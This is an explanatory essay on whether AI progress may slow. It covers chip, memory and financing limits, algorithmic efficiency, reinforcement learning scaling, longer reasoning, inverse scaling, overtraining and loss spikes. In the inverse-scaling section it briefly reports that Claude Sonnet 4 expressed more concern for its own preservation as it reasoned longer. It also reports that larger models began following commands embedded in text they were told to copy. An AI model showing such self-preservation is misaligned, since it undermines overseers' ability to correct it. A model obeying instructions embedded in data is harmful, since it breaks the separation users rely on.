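Memory has become a larger part of the cost of chips, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor so that the processor doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Making more processors won't help much without enough of this memory to go with them.

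### Who pays

In 2024 it was unclear whether anyone would pay for such runs, which Sevilla and colleagues thought would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Entrepreneur Middle East, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are together on course to spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023. Not all of that is for AI, but the money is clearly available now.

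Spending can't keep growing at this rate. Fivefold growth in three years is about 1.7-fold a year. Four more years of it would bring the four companies' spending to some $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI also projected that the capital spending of these four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth would depend increasingly on investors' expectations of future profits. The AI100 panel, which Constantin quotes, says that "AI is not yet paying its way" and that its effect doesn't show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

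Epoch AI is calmer about the near future, concluding from a study of Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier. Both judgements may be right, since investors often pay for years before seeing a return. But money is the one input that could contract suddenly. Chips already in place keep working if a factory is late, but a loss of investor confidence could halt several companies' orders in the same quarter.

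### Better algorithms as a substitute

A training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Estimates of that gain vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

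In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the gains had come from. The earlier study implied a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important inventions one at a time from small models and measured how much each contributed. Those inventions explained less than a factor of 10, and others, whose effects they estimated from the literature, explained less than another factor of 10. This left a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

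Differences in scale explained most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. When they included gains that depend on scale, measured at the size of the largest models, they could account for a total gain of about 6,900-fold. Over 11 years, a 100-fold gain works out to 1.5-fold a year, a 6,900-fold gain to 2.2-fold a year, and a 22,000-fold gain to 2.5-fold a year.

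These improvements change the exponent of the scaling law. Chen and colleagues claim one for their design, whose advantage had reached 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that factor doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP the factor would be 16. A university that tested the design on small models at 10¹⁸ FLOP would correctly report a twofold gain, and a large company that tested it at 10²⁴ FLOP would correctly report a sixteenfold gain.

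Better algorithms therefore offer less protection against a chip shortage than they appear to. Some algorithmic gains depend on scale, and companies realise them only by building larger models, so a shortage would slow part of algorithmic progress too. Researchers also need chips to test ideas. But a shortage would give them a stronger reason to look for ways to use less computing power, and AI systems that speed up research could help them find more.

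### If hardware growth halved

Suppose physical training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 12.5-fold. If shortages of power, memory or money then made a fivefold increase in physical compute take two years instead of one, physical compute would grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

| Case | Physical compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
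|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| Hardware growth halved | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Growth in both halved | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Hardware growth stops | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, halving hardware growth cuts yearly progress by about a third. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent gain of 15 points a year would fall to about 10, still faster than before 2024. If algorithmic progress also halves, the gain would fall to about 7.5 points a year, slightly below the pre-2024 rate.

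The last row, which assumes that algorithms keep improving at full speed without new hardware, is probably too optimistic, because so much of their past contribution came with increases in scale. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate above, a thousandfold gain would take 17 years. Progress that slow could easily look like a plateau on a chart covering only a few years.

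## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning keep paying off?

Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute. Developers turned to them when larger pre-training runs had become expensive and their results disappointing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that companies mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and that RL became a new focus in 2024 as a way to train models to produce chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's o1 charts, published in September 2024, showed mathematics scores rising with both RL and test-time compute.

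RL was also cheap at first. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates that it added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Companies could therefore use ten times as much RL with little effect on the total cost.

RL initially used little compute, which hid how inefficiently it learns. In pre-training, a model receives a correction at every token. In RL on a verifiable task, it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes only one time in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does.

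### An S-shaped curve

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The pass rate R followed an S-curve in the compute C spent on RL:

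R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the upper limit. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose two training recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1.5. The first has a limit of 50% and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a limit of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 3,000.

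| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 26% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 44% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 57% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 60% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the first, which then stops improving. Khatri and colleagues found several real cases in which a method that looked better with little compute eventually levelled off at lower performance.

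A larger model, larger batches of problems, more room for reasoning and a better loss function (the formula that turns scores into adjustments to the weights) all raised the limit. More precise arithmetic did too. The programs that generated answers and the programs that trained on them rounded numbers differently, so they calculated slightly different probabilities for the same model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated limit from 52% to 61%.

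Other choices, such as how the program averaged errors across attempts or shared work between chips, mainly changed how fast a run approached its limit. The division isn't sharp. Dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the limit when Khatri and colleagues tested that change alone. But when they removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most versions reached about the same limit and differed in speed. Three identical runs also reached limits that varied by about two percentage points, so small differences in the limit are weak evidence.

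For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. With a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts were good but short-range, since doubling the compute is a small step when developers have been multiplying it by ten. The runs were also small by commercial standards. Ignoring differences between chips, the 200,000 GPUs that trained xAI's Grok 4 would use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

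The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes performance on them easier to predict than performance on outside benchmarks. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving.

### Is the upper limit real?

Fitting an S-curve assumes that performance has an upper limit, just as fitting the Chinchilla formula assumes that more training never does harm. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the limit can't be identified reliably until a run is long enough to flatten out. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to results from a model that trains on problems it sets itself, and treats the fitted limit only as a supplement to long runs because the true limit can't be observed.

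Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no limit. They trained a 14-billion-weight model from the Qwen family for 200 steps and found that the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. When the model trained only on mathematics, its results stayed closer to the straight line, but when it trained on mathematics and programming, they bent towards a plateau. Whether a base model appears to have a limit can therefore depend on its training problems. According to the same paper, Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's scores in training were still rising along a straight line of this kind.

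A limit on RL for one model also may not apply to the next. Llama-4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the RL limit could be predicted from pre-training loss in the smallest models it studied. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as a power law in the compute available for RL. A company that stops improving its pre-trained models is therefore likely to get less from RL as well.

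### Does RL teach anything new?

In games such as Go, RL has found strategies that no human taught the program. It is less clear that RL does this for language models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model (the version before RL) could already do.

They rely on a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

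1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first. RL has made the model far more useful in practice but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

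Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. This held across mathematics, programming and questions about images, in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

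They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. On the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the RL model did so for 23 of 25. Their evidence that base models already contain the RL models' reasoning is thinner, because they tested only two problems. On those, the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions.

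Even if the base model sets the limit, RL could still gain a lot by making models more reliable on problems the base model can sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and each left the first-attempt success rate more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a small model could solve.

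### Longer and broader training

Several groups responded to Yue and colleagues. The ProRL project trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported that the trained model found solutions the base model couldn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is the wrong measure because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. It proposes a version that also checks whether the reasoning is correct, and reports that RL improves performance on that measure.

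Cheng and colleagues found that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve in some settings and widens it in others. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts usually fell after RL, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the base model almost always failed, RL raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming contests, adding programming problems to the training mixture reversed the direction of RL's effect. The gains tend to come where the base model seldom succeeds.

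RL can increase the range of problems a model solves within 1,024 attempts without teaching it a new method. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) is about 10%. If RL makes the same method 20 times more common, pass@1,024 rises to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which RL only changes how often a model picks each of its existing strategies.

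They also sorted solutions by method and found that 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so many of these methods were probably not new. The RL model used fewer methods per question, with an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24.

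The dispute matters less as tasks get longer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program picking words at random would eventually write a correct proof, so saying that a base model can do a task is meaningful only if it succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. If a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. It would be misleading to say the base model can do the task, even though it might be able to do every step.

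### When every attempt looks the same

RL depends on variation in the scores of a model's attempts at a problem. The usual algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same problem and adjust the weights according to how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so a model's later attempts resemble them more closely and vary less. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model is choosing between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance. A sharp fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

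Suppose a model uses a familiar method 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. The unusual method has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. If training on easy problems reduces its frequency to 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%. If harder problems need the unusual method, the model will rarely try it and so will rarely be rewarded for it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the result as a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement although a better solution exists elsewhere.

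*UloRL* (2025) attributes entropy collapse to repeated training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When those tokens were left out of training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes the collapse to tokens in above-average attempts, and finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy.

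When a run stalls this way, its method caused the plateau, and a better method can restart progress. But the loss of variety in a model's output only partly explains why it solves a narrower range of problems. Yue and colleagues made an RL model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The model then solved slightly more problems at large k, but still fewer than the base model.

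### The rising price of RL

Ord argues for a slowdown even if RL never hits a limit, because RL takes much more compute than longer reasoning to produce the same gain. In the o1 charts, multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute. The gap is about the same in log-odds, so it isn't an artifact of the percentage scale. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

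He then makes a rougher comparison with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggests that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more test-time compute, and therefore about a million times more RL compute.

These poor returns were acceptable while RL was a tiny part of the budget. Each row below shows a tenfold increase in RL compute, which Ord estimates helps about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

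| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the 100% mark by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected cheap growth to end after one more tenfold increase. The November version allowed for "a further 10x or 100x".

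The arithmetic is sound, but companies won't necessarily stop at the 100% mark. Suppose a company at that point has spent $1 billion training a model and spends $2 billion a year running it. Increasing RL tenfold would add $4.5 billion to the training bill, while tripling the length of the model's reasoning would add $4 billion a year to the running costs. The two cost about the same in the first year, but RL is cheaper after that because the company pays for it only once. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which makes expensive RL easier to justify.

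The slope is less certain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read it from a few points on charts for two early models that OpenAI trained when it had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope at the frontier would close the gap between RL and test-time compute, though their experiments were at much smaller scales.

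On Ord's timetable, a slowdown could have begun in 2026, but in September the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising about as fast as before. This counts against his suggestion that the field may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. His narrower claim about cost is still open, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, and better algorithms, larger pre-training runs or longer reasoning could have made up for weaker returns from RL.

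### What longer reasoning buys

Test-time compute also has diminishing returns. Ord finds that accuracy rises from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute on several benchmarks and models, although some combinations level off below 80% or climb more slowly. If answers that are right 20% of the time cost 10 cents each, answers that are right 50% of the time would cost $1 and those right 80% of the time would cost $10. Some of the improvement people credit to RL also comes from test-time compute. When Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it probably came from, most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which RL had made useful.

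Users pay for longer reasoning on every question, whereas training is a one-time expense. But the price of a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a $10 answer would cost $1 to $2 a year later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, so it had improved in some way other than by reasoning longer. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI adds that prices may appear to fall faster on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because small models trained on a larger model's solutions do unusually well on tests.

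The returns to compute are harder to judge for agents because longer tasks naturally take more compute. Ord finds in METR's data that every agent shows diminishing returns as spending rises, until its time horizon stops growing. Human costs, by contrast, rise in proportion to the length of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a gain comes from inference scaling (using more test-time compute) only if the agent's cost rises relative to what a person would charge.

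For example, one agent might complete a $100 job for $5, and its successor an $800 job for $40. The second agent uses eight times as much compute, but both cost 5% of the human price, so the newer one is no less economical. Spending more on a single agent gives poor returns in Ord's data, but a new model can perform better at every level of spending.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, a form of inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect. In the simplest, models had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, when the question also contained irrelevant statistics or computer code. In other tasks, models had to predict grades from facts, some of them misleading, or solve logic puzzles with many connected clues.

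They tested nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1 and two from the Qwen family. In one set-up, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let it decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 answered counting questions almost perfectly with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the questions included distracting statistics, and to about 80% when they included distracting code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with longer reasoning on questions with five statistical distractions, but only when it chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved on the questions with code when told to reason for longer.

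Gema and colleagues describe five ways in which long reasoning went wrong:

- Claude models got distracted by irrelevant details. Some considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions.
- OpenAI's models ignored the distractions but were misled by familiar wording. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, o3 seemed to treat it as a hard one.
- In predicting grades, models abandoned sensible assumptions for misleading patterns. A few worked examples largely corrected this.
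- Models lost track of the clues in logic puzzles.
- Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation in longer reasoning.

Results from models that chose their own length are weaker evidence of harm, because a model may write more because it is already confused. This matters most for the logic puzzles. Longer answers were generally worse there when models chose the length, but asking for more reasoning helped some models. Opus 4's decline in counting is more convincing because it also appeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

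Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to produce failures, so the results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. Accuracy held up with longer reasoning on four standard arithmetic benchmarks. It also mostly held up on tasks from an earlier contest that had collected examples of larger models doing worse, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on tasks where increasing model size does.

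In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning by adding prompts such as "Wait". Accuracy on ordinary mathematics benchmarks rose at first and then fell. They argue that extra reasoning makes the answers more varied. When a model's typical answer is slightly off, a little more variation makes it more likely to reach the correct one, but too much makes it less likely. Using the same compute for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer worked better. Pushing a model past the point where it would have stopped may do more harm than letting it work through a hard problem, which could explain why Gema and colleagues saw no such fall in arithmetic.

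Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether 2026 models still get worse with longer reasoning. Newer models reason more briefly, which may help but doesn't guarantee a fix. Anthropic had already made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, yet Sonnet 4 still did worse on both kinds of counting question as it reasoned for longer. Rising benchmark averages don't show that the problem is gone either, because Opus 4 was among the best models of its time and could still miscount two pieces of fruit.

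## Can a larger or longer-trained model perform worse?

Making a model larger, training it for longer, or having it reason for longer can lower its accuracy. In several known cases, the pre-training loss improves while something else gets worse, so the loss curve doesn't show the decline.

### Questions that larger models got wrong

In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organisers tested models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. They also checked that the questions were fair, and people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. They proposed four causes for the larger models' worse performance.

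| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | 4 | Told to end a famous saying with a new word, the model gives the usual ending |
| The model imitates human errors | 1 | It rejects a valid form of argument that people often get wrong |
| The model does an easier, similar task | 4 | It ignores the word "not" in a question |
| Worked examples mislead the model | 2 | It judges a bet by whether it won, because good bets always won in the examples |

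The task with the missed "not" is called NeQA. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and guesses. A larger one connects beagles with dogs but misses the negation, so it confidently picks the wrong answer. A model that also understood the negation would get it right. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

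| Model | Guesses | Ignores "not" | Understands the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Large | 0% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The medium model has learned more than the small one but scores less than half as much. In the Inverse Scaling Prize contest, many models fell below chance on NeQA at around 10²² FLOP of training compute.

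Some of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion weights and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one and fell throughout on four. When the question included one worked example, performance on those four levelled off or turned upward too. But the largest PaLM was still near chance on NeQA, and on several tasks it did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic task but below chance on the famous sayings.

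Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another winning task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. They improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, then got worse as they became able to follow the embedded commands. Training models to follow instructions may have worsened the decline.

In the contest's logic task, the right answer was always "yes", so a small model could score 100% without any logic by saying "yes" to everything. The chart's drop in score from that model to a larger one would then overstate the loss of ability. Entrants were also looking for failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

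*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger open models, up to 405 billion weights, did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. The gap on those problems was very large, partly because the study selected problems that showed a gap. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text had beaten a larger one. When both reasoned step by step, the smaller model kept its lead in 96 cases and fell behind in 101, and the median lead dropped to zero. Some of that change may have occurred because the original leads were partly luck. Inverse scaling therefore still exists in 2026 on a minority of tasks, at least in open models.

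### Too much pre-training

After pre-training a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on narrower material such as examples of following instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion weights. More pre-training always improved performance before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on following instructions than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It performed only as well as a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

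Their explanation is that long pre-training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage grew with the number of tokens the model had read. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the harm:

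increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature.

Curvature, or sharpness, is how steeply the pre-training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Suppose fine-tuning always moves the weights the same distance, and curvature doubles whenever the amount of pre-training text doubles.

| Tokens read | Loss before fine-tuning | Increase from fine-tuning | Loss afterwards |
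|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.60 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| 2 trillion | 2.50 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| 4 trillion | 2.44 | 0.16 | 2.60 |

As pre-training continues, its gains shrink while the damage from fine-tuning grows, so beyond some point extra pre-training makes the fine-tuned model worse. Springer and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in a simple linear network if the fine-tuning task differs enough from the pre-training task and nothing keeps the weights near their pre-trained values. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning reduce the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

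The effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight. A 7-billion-weight model showed no sign of it at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. Nobody has established that the ratio of tokens to weights determines when the effect starts. If it does, Llama 3 8B came fairly close to the threshold with its 15 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion weights would need 2,500 trillion tokens to reach it, about eight times the estimated stock of public text.

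Later work attributes much of the damage to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which developers usually lower late in pre-training to reduce the loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured curvature in two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run. Curvature held steady as the models trained on more text, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In one of the models, SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to do more damage at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, but the amount of text alone doesn't easily explain the timing.

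If they are right, a different training recipe should help, and it does. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) never lowered the learning rate, and their models of 1 and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning, even when overtrained. Watts and colleagues used a training method that favours regions of low curvature. In a 60-million-weight model, fine-tuning on computer code then raised the pre-training loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. When they applied the method to only the last 50 billion of a model's 4 trillion training tokens, the model lost 31% less of its earlier abilities after fine-tuning on mathematics. These recipes can leave the model slightly worse before fine-tuning, so a developer who compares only pre-training losses would reject them.

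### Building on an old model

Overtraining also matters to a developer who wants to save money by enlarging an existing model or continuing its pre-training on new material. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments and fitted the formula

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first round of training and D₂ the number in the second. With a larger D₁, the second round starts from a better model, but the exponent on D₂ is smaller, so each further token improves the model less. In one comparison, a model that grew from 0.5 to 1 billion weights was ahead at first, but a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

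This is mostly diminishing returns, but the formula also predicts degradation. With a long enough second round, the model with more first-round training should end up worse. Liew and Kato looked for this in a small model trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it happened. According to the formula, more second-round training would raise the loss only if D₁ exceeded roughly 10¹⁷ tokens, over 300 times the stock of public text, and Liew and Kato expect the formula to fail long before that.

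### Sudden jumps in the loss

Training can also go wrong partway through. A loss spike is a sharp jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. The loss usually recovers, but *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss never recovered by itself. The run would have kept using compute without producing a good model.

One cause is taking steps that are too large for the curvature. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 1, the step lands at the bottom. If it is 2.2, the step overshoots and ends up 20% further away on the other side. The loss then grows by 44% with each step and is 38 times as high after ten. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the same overshooting in a model with two weights, where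 the valley is steeper in some places than in others.

Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, divides each step by a running estimate of how large recent gradients (the signals that determine the direction of each adjustment) have been. When gradients stay small, the estimate shrinks and the steps grow until they are too large for the curvature. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern before all seven loss spikes in a small transformer. A setting called β₂ controls how quickly old gradients lose influence on the estimate. Their influence halves in about 700 steps when β₂ is 0.999, and in about 14 when it is 0.95. Lowering β₂ lets Adam react sooner, and it made spikes rarer in a model with 187 million weights.

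Bad training text alone doesn't explain loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that when PaLM's developers fed the text that had preceded a spike to the model at other points in training, the spike didn't happen again. Standard remedies now include lowering β₂, rescaling the signals before each layer, and adding a penalty (z-loss) that stops the model's raw scores from growing too large. If a spike still does harm, developers restart from a saved version of the model.

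Spikes still occur. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority came in the first 40% of that model's training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a later family of models, and in a comparable 32-billion-weight model from that family, only 52% came that early. The family's developers, whose largest model has 375 billion weights, still relied on restarts and rollbacks. Researchers don't yet know which of the proposed causes is at work in runs of this size. So far, spikes have mainly wasted developers' time and compute.

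### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains on one task after another for long enough may lose the ability to learn new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, in which the network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. A follow-up appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

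One likely cause is inactive units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, it always outputs zero, training no longer adjusts it, and it can't recover. As inactive units build up, the network has fewer units that can still learn. Researchers have also blamed rising curvature of the loss and weights that grow too large.

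Dohare and colleagues restored the network's ability to keep learning with continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. Ordinary pre-training mixes its material together, so it is less prone to the problem than training that continues for years as developers update a model. RL is more prone to it, because the training data comes from the model's own behaviour, which keeps changing.

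### Larger game players that lost

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained versions with networks of different sizes. At Connect Four and Pentago, larger networks played better until they came close to perfect play. At checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size and then fell.

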